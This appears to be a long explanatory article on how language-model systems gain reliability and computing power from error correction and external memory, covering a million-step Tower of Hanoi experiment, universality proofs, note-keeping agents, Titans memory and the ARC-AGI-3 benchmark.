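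Meyerson and colleagues used $k=3$, so each move required at least three answers and the full solution required more than three million. In tests of single moves, small models made about as few errors as more expensive reasoning models. The researchers estimate that choosing GPT-4.1 mini saved thousands of dollars.

Their cost formula also shows when dividing the task lowers the cost. If each move is 99.9% reliable, giving each call 100 moves instead of one raises the expected cost by only about 10%, while giving it 10,000 multiplies the cost by about 22,000. These figures assume that the error rate stays the same in a longer context, but Meyerson and colleagues expect it to rise.

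### When the votes are wrong together

Voting also assumes that errors are independent. If repeated answers to the same move share a mistake, the mistake will win the vote. In a trial that ran 10,000 moves twice, GPT-4.1 mini never got the same move wrong both times. In the full puzzle, though, the first two answers to a move were both wrong more often than expected by chance, at least before the researchers discarded suspect responses.

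The harness discards any response that is badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Responses of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. In one long response, the model incorrectly treated a disk with another on top of it as movable, found several legal moves where the strategy should leave only one, and repeated the same reasoning until it ran out of tokens. Each move needs very little reasoning, so a long response was a sign that the reasoning had gone wrong.

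Move 10,241 took 18 rounds of voting. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, but in some responses the model read one peg from the wrong end. It mistook disk 14 for the top disk, which was disk 2, and moved disk 13 onto that peg. The correct answer eventually won the vote, but if the misreading had been slightly more common, it could have ruined the whole solution.

### What the procedure supplied

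GPT-4.1 mini applied a two-sentence rule to a position and wrote out the result, with about one error in a thousand tries. The researchers and their software did the rest, including choosing the strategy, dividing up the task, passing on the position, and correcting errors. Without error correction, the model would almost certainly have failed somewhere in the million moves. Error correction also depends on the model, because voting increases errors if a wrong answer is more likely than the right one.

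When the prompt doesn't contain a strategy, the models suggest this one most often. But an ordinary program could apply the same rule a million times without any model, as Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), a summary from the company whose lab led the work, describes the achievement as "flawless execution of a known plan". The result is therefore little evidence of how models would handle problems where nobody has worked out the steps in advance.

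A smaller experiment left more of the planning to the model. GPT-4.1 mini broke multiplication problems into parts itself, and separate calls voted on how to split each problem and on the answers. With enough votes, the system solved all the problems with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers.

The Hanoi experiment also helps explain Apple's results. When the model saw only the current position, its error rate changed little as the number of disks increased. Positions with more disks are therefore not much harder, and the collapse more likely comes from the length of the answer or from the model losing track of the position.

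The result is a clear counterexample to LeCun's argument that only a different kind of model could complete such long tasks, since GPT-4.1 mini wrote every answer token by token. His argument assumes that nothing corrects an error, but here the harness corrected errors.

### Correction within a single chain of thought

A model can also correct itself without voting. As a commenter on *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* points out, it can write a wrong answer while reasoning, detect the mistake and replace it. When von Recum and colleagues interrupted reasoning models with false statements, the models usually recovered this way.

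In Apple's tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could correct its mistakes on medium puzzles, where it usually tried wrong solutions before it found a correct one. On hard puzzles, it often stuck with an early mistake, and in the Tower of Hanoi with eight or more disks, almost none of the solutions in its reasoning were correct. A model had less room to correct mistakes in its final list of moves than in its reasoning. It could undo a legal move that didn't help, because the simulator accepted detours, but a single illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

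There is little evidence on newer models. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tests models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview on nine puzzles, one of which is the Tower of Hanoi. As its title indicates, it still finds limits when puzzles become more complex. A search found no scores on Apple's puzzles for the leading models of late 2026.

The closest substitute is Lee's test with 1,000 room swaps, which is about as long as a ten-disk puzzle. Three current models passed it on all five lists without tools. A model that left one error per thousand swaps uncorrected would pass all five less than 1% of the time, so these models' uncorrected error rates are probably lower. In the Tower of Hanoi, a model that left one error per 10,000 moves uncorrected would solve ten disks about 90% of the time, but would almost never solve twenty in a single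 attempt.

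## A language model with external memory as a universal computer

In the Tower of Hanoi experiment, software kept the current position outside the model and copied it into each new prompt. Schuurmans (2023) had earlier used a similar arrangement in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* to prove that a language model with unlimited external memory can, in principle, run any algorithm. He did this by making an existing model imitate a Turing machine.

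### A tape and a table of rules

Alan Turing described this imaginary machine in 1936. It has an endless tape divided into cells, with one symbol in each, and a head that sits over one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of a fixed number of states. At each step, it looks up its state and the symbol under the head in a table of rules. The matching rule determines which symbol to write, whether to move one cell left or right, and which state comes next.

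The table is finite and never changes, but the tape has no limit. According to the Church–Turing thesis, a widely accepted assumption, Turing machines can carry out any algorithm. Some of them are universal, meaning they can imitate any other Turing machine if their tape contains a description of it. Any system that can simulate a universal machine is therefore universal too, or "Turing-complete".

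Schuurmans chose one of the smallest known universal machines, which Turlough Neary and Damien Woods published in 2009. It has 15 states, named A to O, and two symbols, 0 and 1. Its table has 30 entries, including these six:

| State | Symbol read | Symbol written | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | Right | B |
| A | 1 | 1 | Right | A |
| B | 0 | 1 | Right | C |
| B | 1 | 1 | Right | A |
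| C | 0 | 0 | Left | G |
| C | 1 | 0 | Left | E |

### The limit on a model without a store

A finite automaton has states and rules but no tape. A language model with a bounded context window is equivalent to a finite automaton if it always gives the same output for the same input. Its next token depends only on the text in the window, and the window can hold only a finite number of different texts. With the small OLMo 2 model's 100,278 possible tokens and a window of 4,096 tokens, there are about $10^{20485}$ such texts.

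A finite automaton can compose any list of S5 permutations, but it can't check whether the second half of a text of any length repeats the first half. Suppose a model reads the text piece by piece and keeps only what fits in its window. Once the halves are longer than the window, there are more possible first halves than possible window contents. At least two different first halves must leave the same text in the window, so the model can't distinguish them.

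This seems to conflict with the proofs that transformers can simulate any Turing machine if they write enough steps. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, explain that most of these proofs let the context window grow with the text, and often the numerical precision as well. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction lets both grow. In effect, such proofs describe a series of ever larger models, whereas a real model has a fixed window and fixed precision.

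### One cycle of the machine

Schuurmans used Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, as the processor. The memory was a dictionary, which stores a value under each name. Cell 42 of the tape, for example, was the entry named "42". An entry named "i" held the position of the head, and one named "op" held the next prompt for the model. The dictionary also contained 15 prompts, one for each state of the Turing machine.

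A short Python program connects the language model to the dictionary that serves as its external memory. The program finds fixed patterns in text, inserts stored values and updates the dictionary. Schuurmans limited it to operations that a finite automaton could perform, apart from the dictionary, because a more powerful program could have been universal without the model.

Each prompt begins with worked examples of how to evaluate a condition. Prompt A then gives a default result for reading 0 and another result that applies if the symbol is 1. Suppose the head is at cell 42, which contains a 0, and the machine is in state A. One cycle then works as follows:

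1. The program fetches prompt A from "op". The prompt has a placeholder for the symbol under the head, so the program looks up "i", finds 42, looks up cell 42 and inserts the 0.
2. The model receives the prompt, in which the condition now reads "if 0==1". The condition is false, so the model outputs the default result, `op="%[B]" %[i]="0" i+=1`.
3. The program replaces `%[B]` with the text of prompt B and `%[i]` with 42. It then stores prompt B in "op", writes 0 in cell 42 and raises "i" to 43.

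The machine has written 0, moved right and gone to state B, as the first row of the table requires. The program repeats the cycle until "op" contains the word "halt". If the next cells also contain 0, the first four cycles are:

| Cycle | State | Cell | Symbol read | Symbol written | Next cell | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 42 | 0 | 0 | 43 | B |
| 2 | B | 43 | 0 | 1 | 44 | C |
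| 3 | C | 44 | 0 | 0 | 43 | G |
| 4 | G | 43 | 1 | 1 | 42 | G |

In the fourth cycle, the head returns to cell 43 and reads the 1 from the second cycle. The model's context contains nothing from that cycle, so the information comes entirely from the dictionary.

### Why 29 checks are enough

The model's prompt depends only on the machine's current state and the symbol it reads, not on the head's position or the rest of the tape. The 15 states and 2 symbols give 30 combinations but only 29 different prompts, because in state F the machine does the same thing for both symbols. Schuurmans set the temperature to zero so that the model would always give the same output for the same prompt, then ran all 29 prompts and got the correct output each time.

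The rest of the proof is by induction. At the start, the dictionary matches the Turing machine's tape, head position and state. If the dictionary and the machine match before a cycle and the model's output is correct, they match after it. The model can only receive one of the 29 prompts and answers all of them correctly, so the dictionary and the machine match after any number of cycles. The Hanoi prompts, by contrast, contained the whole position, so the solution involved more than a million different prompts, and the model could go wrong on any of them.

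Schuurmans didn't change any of the model's weights. Earlier proofs of universality for neural networks relied on specially chosen weights, typically with unlimited or very high precision, so they didn't apply to existing language models.

The model's behaviour was brittle, however. Some other models failed the test, and the prompts needed a lot of adjustment. Schuurmans couldn't get the model to follow "if-then-else" instructions reliably, so the prompts use only "if-then". A universal machine with only six states and four symbols was harder to simulate because each state needs three conditions. A system can therefore be capable of running any algorithm in principle even if its model doesn't reliably follow simple conditional instructions.

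### A string in place of the dictionary

One objection is that the Python program performs much of the computation. In each cycle, the model only has to check whether a digit is 1 and copy one of two results from its prompt. The program finds the right cell, changes its contents and moves the head.

Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini accept in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) that the outside program weakens the earlier result. They replace the dictionary with a single string of symbols, which can be much longer than the model's context. At each step, the model reads the first two symbols and its output goes on the end of the string. The first symbol is then deleted, and the step repeats. This is a Lag system, a type of rewriting system that Hao Wang proved universal in 1963.

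The string works like a tape joined into a ring. If the model always copies the first symbol, the whole string passes from front to back and returns to its original order. The model can also make changes as the symbols pass. This simplified example moves the head, marked with a star, one place to the left:

| Step | Symbols read | Symbol added | String after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | a b c* d |
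| 1 | a b | a | b c* d a |
| 2 | b c* | b* | c* d a b* |
| 3 | c* d | c | d a b* c |
| 4 | d a | d | a b* c d |

Moving right is much harder. The symbol that replaces b can depend on c, its neighbour to the right, but not on a, its neighbour to the left. A mark can therefore travel only leftwards, and it has to go almost all the way round the ring to reach the cell on the right. Extra marks record where the move began and when it should stop. For a string of $n$ symbols, the full construction takes $2n$ steps to move the head left, but

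$$n(n-1)^2+3n$$

to move it right, if it doesn't reach the end of the tape. With 1,000 symbols, that is 2,000 steps for a left move and 998,004,000 for a right move, and each step is a separate call to the model.

The tape must also be able to grow. When the head reaches a marker at the end, the model outputs two symbols, a blank cell and a new end marker, so the string becomes one symbol longer. Schuurmans and colleagues prove that if the model only ever adds one symbol for each one that drops out, the system can't be universal, because its memory never grows beyond the length of the original string.

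For the same 15-state machine, the construction produces 2,027 rules over 262 symbols. Only 16 of the rules output two symbols. Each symbol encodes a cell's contents, any marks needed to move the head, and the machine's state if the head is at that cell. The researchers put all the rules in a prompt for Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001 and added the two current symbols at each step. At temperature zero, the model applied all 2,027 rules correctly. The rest of the proof is the same as with the 29 prompts.

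This largely answers the objection, since the model's own outputs now move the head and change the state. Ordinary software still has to store the string, pass two symbols at a time to the model and add its output to the end. The string is still an external memory, because most of it is outside the context at any moment. Schuurmans and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure might seem peculiar, since the model learned to predict the token right after its context, not one at the far end of a long string.

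Google has deprecated Gemini 1.5 Pro, so outsiders can no longer repeat such tests on it. Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) therefore used an open-weight model from Meta, Llama-4-17B-128E-Instruct, in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*. The Meta model also applied every rule correctly, in a smaller system of 1,857 rules over 249 symbols.

### How little a universal system needs

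Replacing Flan-U-PaLM with a list of the 29 prompts and their correct outputs would not change the system's behavior, so the system would still be universal. Universality therefore requires no more of the model than a short lookup table could provide, as long as the memory is unlimited.

The version with a string also works with much simpler next-token predictors. Schuurmans and colleagues show that a 4-gram model, which predicts each token from only the previous three, can simulate any Turing machine using the same procedure. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Turing completeness isn't very hard to achieve and that most general-purpose programming languages have it.

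Even an untrained network can be universal. Lewandowski and colleagues left the random weights of their networks unchanged and trained only an encoder and a decoder, which translate between the symbols of the rules and the network's inputs and outputs. They tried three architectures with 30 random starting points, and every network that worked with lists of 64 numbers applied all 1,857 rules correctly. They conclude that training makes language models easier to program, because people can then use ordinary language, but doesn't give them more computing power.

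The encoder and decoder learned from the rules, so they may supply much of what the random network lacks. But if networks that have learned nothing can be universal, universality can't explain why trained models are useful.

Universality depends more on how the software manages the context. Cui and colleagues compare what the same kind of transformer, with a fixed window and fixed precision, can compute under different arrangements:

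| What the software does with text that doesn't fit | What the system can compute |
|---|---|
| Replaces earlier text with a short summary | No more than a finite automaton |
| Reads from the front of a string and adds one token to the end | What a Turing machine can compute with memory proportional to the input |
| Lets the model read and write an unlimited memory | Anything a Turing machine can compute |

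The finite-automaton limit therefore applies to the model on its own and may not apply to a system that contains it. Calling a model a "mere next-token predictor" doesn't show that there are algorithms such a system can't run. But the model isn't always what makes the system universal. Cui and colleagues point out that if the software can run Python programs, the system is universal whatever the model does.

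### From possible programs to useful ones

Lewandowski and colleagues go further. They argue that because some prompt exists for every computable behaviour, failures at planning or reasoning aren't due to limits on what language models can compute. In principle, users just haven't found the right prompt. They acknowledge that such prompts can be hard to find, but this difficulty matters more than their argument suggests. The right prompt might contain a complete program for the task, in which case someone must already have worked out how to solve it. In the universality proofs, the model executes a program but doesn't choose or write it.

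A capability assessment usually tests whether a model can produce a solution from a description of the problem, and universality doesn't help to answer that. GPT-4 nearly always failed to decode shift ciphers with a shift of 2, although the algorithm takes a few lines of code and any universal system can run it. As Cui and colleagues put it, Turing-completeness doesn't establish whether a model can "acquire, generalize, or robustly use" a solution.

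The proofs also avoid model errors in a way that few real tasks allow. Schuurmans could test every prompt in advance because there were only 29. A system that writes software or searches documents keeps receiving untested text, and one mistake saved to memory can affect everything that follows. Its reliability depends on how often the model errs and whether anything corrects its mistakes, as in the Tower of Hanoi.

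No real memory is unlimited, so strictly speaking, even a laptop is a finite automaton. People still treat it as a general-purpose computer because its memory is large and they can add more, and the same reasoning applies to a language model with a database. However, a universal computer can still be slow. A laptop can compare two digits in a tiny fraction of a second, while Flan-U-PaLM needs a pass through a network with 540 billion parameters for each token of its answer.

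## Notes carried from task to task, and memory built into the network

In the proofs that a language model with external memory is a universal computer, people wrote the program and the model only executed it. A model can also write the contents of its memory itself. *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) lets a model keep a file of notes, which it reads before each problem and revises between problems. The weights never change, so the model can benefit from earlier problems only through the file.

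### How the notes change

Let $x_i$ be the problem at position $i$ in the sequence and $M_i$ the notes at that point. In the cumulative version of the system, each problem takes two calls to the model:

$$\tilde{y}_i=\mathrm{Gen}(x_i,M_i),\qquad M_{i+1}=\mathrm{Cur}(M_i,x_i,\tilde{y}_i)$$

1. The harness puts the notes and the new problem into a prompt, and the model writes a solution $\tilde{y}_i$. If the solution contains Python code, the harness can run it.
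2. A second prompt (Cur, for "curator") contains the notes, the problem and the solution. The model rewrites the notes, and may add a method that seems to work, correct an old entry or delete one.
3. The harness replaces the old notes with the new ones and goes on to the next problem.

Nobody tells the model whether its answer was right, so it has to judge that for itself before it changes the notes.

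In the retrieval version, the model revises the notes before it solves a new problem. The harness finds the three most similar earlier problems, and the model updates the notes using those problems and its own earlier answers.

Suzgun and colleagues compared both versions with a plain prompt and two other set-ups. One used the full system's detailed instructions, including encouragement to write Python, but kept the notes empty. The other pasted similar past problems and their answers into the prompt unedited.

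### One program for a hundred puzzles

In the Game of 24, the player makes 24 from four numbers, using each once. For 7, 7, 8 and 11, one answer is 8 × (7 + 7 − 11). In equation balancing, the model fills in the missing operators in expressions such as 1 ? 2 ? 3 = 6. The table shows accuracy on 100 Game of 24 puzzles and on some of the other tests.

| Task and model | Plain prompt | Detailed prompt, empty notes | Past answers pasted in | Cumulative notes | Notes with retrieval |
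|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24, GPT-4o | 10.0% | 19.0% | 6.0% | 93.0% | 99.0% |
| Game of 24, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.0% | 10.0% | 11.0% | 14.0% | 14.0% |
| Equation balancing, GPT-4o | 50.0% | 88.0% | 100% | 100% | 99.2% |
| AIME 2020–2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.7% | 30.1% | 39.1% | 38.4% | 40.6% |
| GPQA-Diamond, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.6% | 60.1% | 63.6% | 61.1% | 68.7% |
| Engineering questions, GPT-4o | 53.2% | 51.6% | 48.8% | 44.0% | 51.2% |

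Early in a series of Game of 24 puzzles, GPT-4o wrote a Python program that tries every combination. Four numbers have up to 24 orders, 64 choices of operators and 5 ways to place the brackets. That makes at most 7,680 expressions, which a computer can check almost instantly. GPT-4o saved the program in its notes and used more or less the same code for the puzzles that followed.

The notes therefore held a procedure that GPT-4o could already write. What changed was how consistently it used the procedure. Suppose a model thinks of the program on one puzzle in five. Without notes, it uses the program on a fifth of the puzzles. With notes, the chance that it has found the program within ten puzzles is

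$$1-0.8^{10}\approx0.89$$

and it can then use the program every time. Venhoff and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about reinforcement learning, which mainly taught their models when to take steps that the base model could already take. Here, a text file had that effect without any training.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the same instructions and the same kind of file, but it kept doing the arithmetic by hand and gained almost nothing. Notes can preserve a good method only if the model comes up with one. The score of 99% is also less certain than it looks, because a single early discovery decided the result for nearly all the later puzzles. The test therefore provides much less independent evidence than 100 separate successes would.

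In other tests, much of the improvement came from the prompt. Claude's accuracy on five years of AIME problems rose from 6.7% to 40.6% with notes, but the detailed prompt alone raised it to 30.1%. Pasting in past answers brought it to 39.1%, so editing them into notes added little. Selecting what to keep worked better than keeping everything. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 20.0% to 13.3% when the harness added the entire history to the prompt, and rose to 40.0% with notes and retrieval.

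### Lessons from successes and failures

Notes are easy to reuse across puzzles of one type, because one program solves them all. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested a memory for agents that navigate websites or repair software, where each task needs a different series of actions.

After every task, a language model judges whether the agent succeeded, and the agent's model extracts several lessons from the attempt. Each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and a few lines of advice. Before the next task, the harness searches for similar earlier tasks and adds their lessons to the agent's instructions. Early lessons about finding a user's information, for example, covered which links to follow, and later ones included checking the results against the task's requirements. The system adds new lessons to the store but has no step for removing old ones.

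| Benchmark and model | Without memory | With ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena (web tasks), Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 48.8% |
| WebArena, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 53.9% |
| WebArena, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 46.3% |
| SWE-Bench-Verified (software repair), Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.2% | 38.8% |
| SWE-Bench-Verified, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.0% | 57.4% |

Recording lessons from failures as well as successes improved results. On WebArena's shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 39.0% of the time without memory, 46.5% with lessons from successes only, and 49.7% with lessons from both. The judge was right only 72.7% of the time, but simulated judges with accuracies between 70% and 90% led to similar results. This may be because a lesson from a misjudged attempt can still contain sound advice.

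Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, keep a long list whose entries may contain strategies, common mistakes or ready-made code. Counters on each entry track how often the model has marked it as helpful or harmful. One call to the model attempts the task, a second draws lessons from the attempt, and a third turns those lessons into new entries. Ordinary code then merges these into the list, and a separate step removes near-duplicates.

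Merging notes by code avoids a weakness of Dynamic Cheatsheet, where the model rewrites the whole file and can lose most of it. Zhang and colleagues ran that system on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps such as email. At step 60, the notes were 18,282 tokens long and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had without notes. Suzgun and colleagues had seen a milder form of this problem, where a model wrote that earlier content was preserved instead of copying it out.

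On AppWorld, Zhang and colleagues report gains of up to 17.1% using feedback from running the agent's code, without access to correct answers. Their average gain of 10.6% on agent tasks is relative to other methods of adapting the prompt, so it doesn't measure the difference between having notes and having none.

A successor, *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026), lets the system revise its instructions for building the notes as well as the notes themselves. The resulting contexts ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens, depending on the task. Its developers report that it needed 4.8 times fewer trial runs than Zhang and colleagues' method and reached higher accuracy on the training tasks.

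### Notes or extra computation

A model with notes usually processes more text, and extra computation can raise accuracy by itself. On AIME 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 494 tokens with the detailed prompt and empty notes, but 1,831 with cumulative notes. Suzgun and colleagues therefore had the model answer each problem three times without notes and took the most common answer. Three answers use about 1,480 tokens, so the comparison with cumulative notes is roughly fair.

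Voting among three answers didn't improve accuracy. On the first exam, accuracy was 36.7% with one answer, 33.3% with voting, and 50.0% with notes. On AIME 2025, it was 23.3% with either one answer or voting, and 36.7% with notes. Each exam has only 30 problems, so the advantage of notes over a single answer was four problems on each.

In a similar test, ReasoningBank improved scores more than repeated attempts without memory did. On WebArena's shopping tasks, taking the best of five attempts without memory raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 39.0% to 42.2%. One attempt with memory reached 49.7%, and five attempts with memory reached 55.1% when the model also compared them to extract better lessons. Memory also reduced the average number of steps across WebArena from 9.7 to 8.3, and on the shopping tasks the reduction was larger for successful attempts than for failed ones. These step counts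 exclude the calls that judge each attempt and write the lessons.

Both comparisons suggest that notes contribute more than extra computation does. But the comparisons come from the developers of the two systems, and a search found no independent study that gave models with and without notes exactly the same number of tokens.

It is also unclear how much notes help models that already reason at length. Suzgun and colleagues saw minimal or inconsistent gains with DeepSeek-R1 and o1. They suggest that these models produced too few reliable solutions to learn from, which is hard to reconcile with such models' high scores in competition mathematics. Their other explanation, that the solutions were too long and wordy to make good notes, is more plausible.

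### A memory made of weights

The systems described so far store text, which reaches the model through its context window. *Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) instead builds a memory into the network. Attention covers a limited stretch of recent text, while a small additional network stores information about older text in its own weights, which keep changing as the model reads.

For each position in the text, fixed matrices turn the list of numbers $x_t$ into a key $k_t=x_tW_K$ and a value $v_t=x_tW_V$. The memory $M$ should produce the value when it receives the key, and its recall error is

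$$\ell(M_{t-1};x_t)=\lVert M_{t-1}(k_t)-v_t\rVert^2$$

The gradient of this error shows how to change the memory's weights to reduce it. Behrouz and colleagues call the gradient "surprise", because it is large when the text differs from what the memory has learned to expect. The weights change according to

$$S_t=\eta_tS_{t-1}-\theta_t\nabla\ell(M_{t-1};x_t)$$

$$M_t=(1-\alpha_t)M_{t-1}+S_t$$

Here $\theta_t$ controls how strongly the current error changes the memory. The momentum term $\eta_tS_{t-1}$ carries over part of the previous change, so details after a surprising event also affect the memory, even if they aren't surprising themselves. The setting $\alpha_t$ controls forgetting, and a value of 1 erases everything stored so far. The model learns during ordinary training how to compute all three settings from the text. To read from the memory, it passes a query through the small network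 without changing the weights.

For example, a memory could have a single weight $m$ and return $mk$ for a key $k$, so the gradient is $2k(mk-v)$. Here $m$ starts at 0 and $\theta$ stays at 0.25. The same key and value appear twice, and then the subject changes.

| Step | Key and value | Gradient | $\eta$ | Change $S$ | $\alpha$ | New weight $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | −4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
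| 2 | 1 and 2 | −2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.8 |

After two steps, the memory returns the correct value, 2. In the third step, the model drops the momentum because the subject has changed, and the stored value shrinks slightly.

Behrouz and colleagues tested models with up to 760 million parameters. In one test, the model has to find a single piece of information in a long irrelevant text. The table shows accuracy on three versions of this task with texts of 16,000 tokens, four times as long as the training texts. The other models also compress what they have read into a fixed-size state.

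| Model | Task A | Task B | Task C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titans, memory output added to the context | 98.4% | 97.4% | 95.2% |
| Titans, memory without attention | 96.2% | 80.2% | 80.6% |
| TTT | 88.4% | 4.4% | 0.0% |
| DeltaNet | 71.4% | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| Mamba2 | 5.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Forgetting and momentum both contributed. In a separate long-context test, the memory without attention scored 92.7%. Removing forgetting lowered the score to 85.6%, and removing momentum lowered it to 87.1%.

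The comparison doesn't include an ordinary transformer, which could keep all 16,000 tokens in its context window. Behrouz and colleagues do compare Titans with large transformers on BABILong, where the answer depends on facts scattered through very long documents. They report that a small version of Titans beat both GPT-4 and a Llama model that had about 70 times as many parameters and could search the text. However, they had fine-tuned Titans for the benchmark and apparently hadn't done the same for the large models.

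The Titans paper also states that its models can solve state-tracking problems outside TC0, the class that contains every problem a standard transformer can solve in a single pass. That would be possible because the memory carries results forward from one part of the text to the next, as written steps do. A person can open a text file of notes and correct or delete an entry, but nobody can read the results stored in Titans' memory, because they are all mixed together in the same weights.

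### Replications and the access-code test

In *Titans Revisited*, Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) built a small version of Titans from its description, since Behrouz and colleagues hadn't published their code. The memory helped, but Titans didn't always beat simpler models. It correctly predicted 5.51% of missing words in news articles with the memory and 5.23% without it, compared with 5.58% for an ordinary model. They attribute the weaker results to splitting the text into short pieces, which limits how much of it attention can cover.

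Di Nepi and colleagues then froze everything except the memory and let it learn from new articles. After 50 passes through the articles, accuracy had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and further passes slowly made it worse. One possible reason is that the frozen matrices no longer suited the changing memory. This casts doubt on the idea that such a model keeps improving at language as it reads. The small replication didn't test whether the memory can hold a particular fact in a long text.

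Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Perplexity*, tested whether changing weights during use can make a model remember a fact. They used three Qwen3 models, not Titans. They showed each model a sentence containing a made-up access code, used the sentence for one small update to a set of added weights, then removed it and asked for the code. All three models assigned the correct answer a higher probability than before, but none produced it in any of 48 attempts.

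Both results can be true because an answer may become more probable without becoming the most probable. If an update raises a code's probability from 1% to 2%, next-token loss falls, but a model that always chooses the most likely token still gives another answer.

With a stronger update, the smallest model recalled 72.9% of the codes, and 54.2% when the question used different words. However, its behaviour stayed intact on only 9.7% of unrelated questions, down from 97.9%. Adding a fact to a text file leaves the weights unchanged. Song and colleagues also reviewed 24 papers on this kind of learning and found that most showed better prediction of related text or better task results, which is weaker evidence than later recall of something a user mentioned once.

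### Facts, procedures and room

The notes for the Game of 24 stored a procedure. ReasoningBank also mostly stores procedures, since its lessons leave out the details of individual tasks. The entries for AppWorld contain knowledge as well as procedures, because an agent has to discover how each app behaves and can save what it learns instead of discovering it again.

Claude's notes on physics and engineering are harder to classify. They were short reference guides to formulas and principles, and Claude's accuracy on physics questions rose from 75.6% with empty notes to 82.0% with notes and retrieval. But Claude wrote the guides without consulting outside sources, so they probably helped it use information already stored in its network.

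Titans mainly increases how much text a model can use. In the long-text tests, the input contained everything the model needed, and the memory let it use text that its limited attention could no longer reach. A transformer with a large enough context window would have had access to the same information.

Memory adds knowledge most clearly when it stores what a user has said, because a model can't deduce a food allergy that someone mentioned last month. *LongMemEval* (2024) tests whether chat assistants can find such facts, combine them across conversations, work out when things happened, notice when something has changed, and decline to answer if the information was never there. It found substantial drops in performance among the systems available at the time.

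More recent memory systems score between 68% and 85%, according to *Beyond Recall* (2026). The scores vary with the model, provider and version of the test. Every answer is something a person explicitly said in the conversation, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that an assistant can draw conclusions about the user. Some later benchmarks go beyond questions and answers. For example, Mem2ActBench, which Song and colleagues mention, tests whether agents use remembered information when they act.

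### When memory does harm

Notes can make a model perform worse. GPT-4o's score on engineering questions fell from 51.6% with empty notes to 44.0% with cumulative notes. On AIME 2024, the smaller GPT-4o-mini solved 20.0% with empty notes but 13.3% with notes and retrieval. Suzgun and colleagues attribute this to weak models producing too few correct solutions, which leaves their notes full of flawed methods.

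Agents have the same problem. AWM, an earlier system that stores workflows, reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate on tasks involving several websites from 10.3% to 3.4%. When Ouyang and colleagues let AWM learn from failed attempts as well as successful ones, its score on the shopping tasks dropped from 44.4% to 42.2%.

A wrong note can do more damage than a wrong answer because the model may apply it to every similar question later. The model also reused its Game of 24 program on later puzzles, but that program was correct, and the model could check its results by doing the arithmetic. Few physics or engineering questions allow such an easy check, so the model is less likely to detect a wrong note.

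Facts can also go out of date. Song and colleagues used a simple keyword search to find access codes in a text store, and in the easy version it found the right passage all 48 times. When the store contained both an old and a corrected code, the right passage never came first in 24 searches. Updating the weights didn't solve the problem either, since the model gave neither code in any of 72 tests. When the corrected note replaced the old one, the model gave only the corrected code in 68 of 72 tests and both codes in the other four.

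## ARC-AGI-3: one model, two ways of managing memory, two scores

Most tests of note-keeping systems come from the people who built them, but an outside organisation has tested one model with two ways of managing its memory. On 3 September 2026, the nonprofit ARC Prize published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games, with one harness and 99.9% with another that managed its memory differently.

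### Games without instructions

Each game, or environment, shows the player a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or select a cell, and nothing changes between moves. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to work them out by trying things. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

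The foundation's paper on the benchmark, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), states that humans can solve 100% of the environments. Ten members of the public tried each environment once, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them completed every level, so the 100% figure doesn't mean that a typical person solves them all. OpenAI estimates from the records of play that the average tester would score 48% on the public environments.

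The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If the median person who completed a level took $h$ actions and the model took $a$, the model's score for that level is

$$S=\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

A model that takes twice as many actions as the median person on a level gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. An unfinished level scores zero, and a cap limits the credit for unusually short solutions. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level environment the fifth has five times the weight of the first. A model that matches people on the first four levels and fails the last gets 10/15, or 66.7%, while one that finishes all five with twice as many actions gets 25%. Astra's score of 62.7% therefore reflects both how many levels it finished and how efficiently it finished them, and isn't the share of games it solved.

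The benchmark counts only actions in the game, so a model can reason at any length before each one. But it has to learn from what it has already seen, and the harness determines how much of that it can still use.

### What each harness kept

The Standard harness lets the model carry notes forward. The prompt in *ARC-AGI-3* includes the sentence "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn." Astra wrote notes in a compact notation of its own. In one note, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", P is the player's position and "empty" means the player was carrying nothing.

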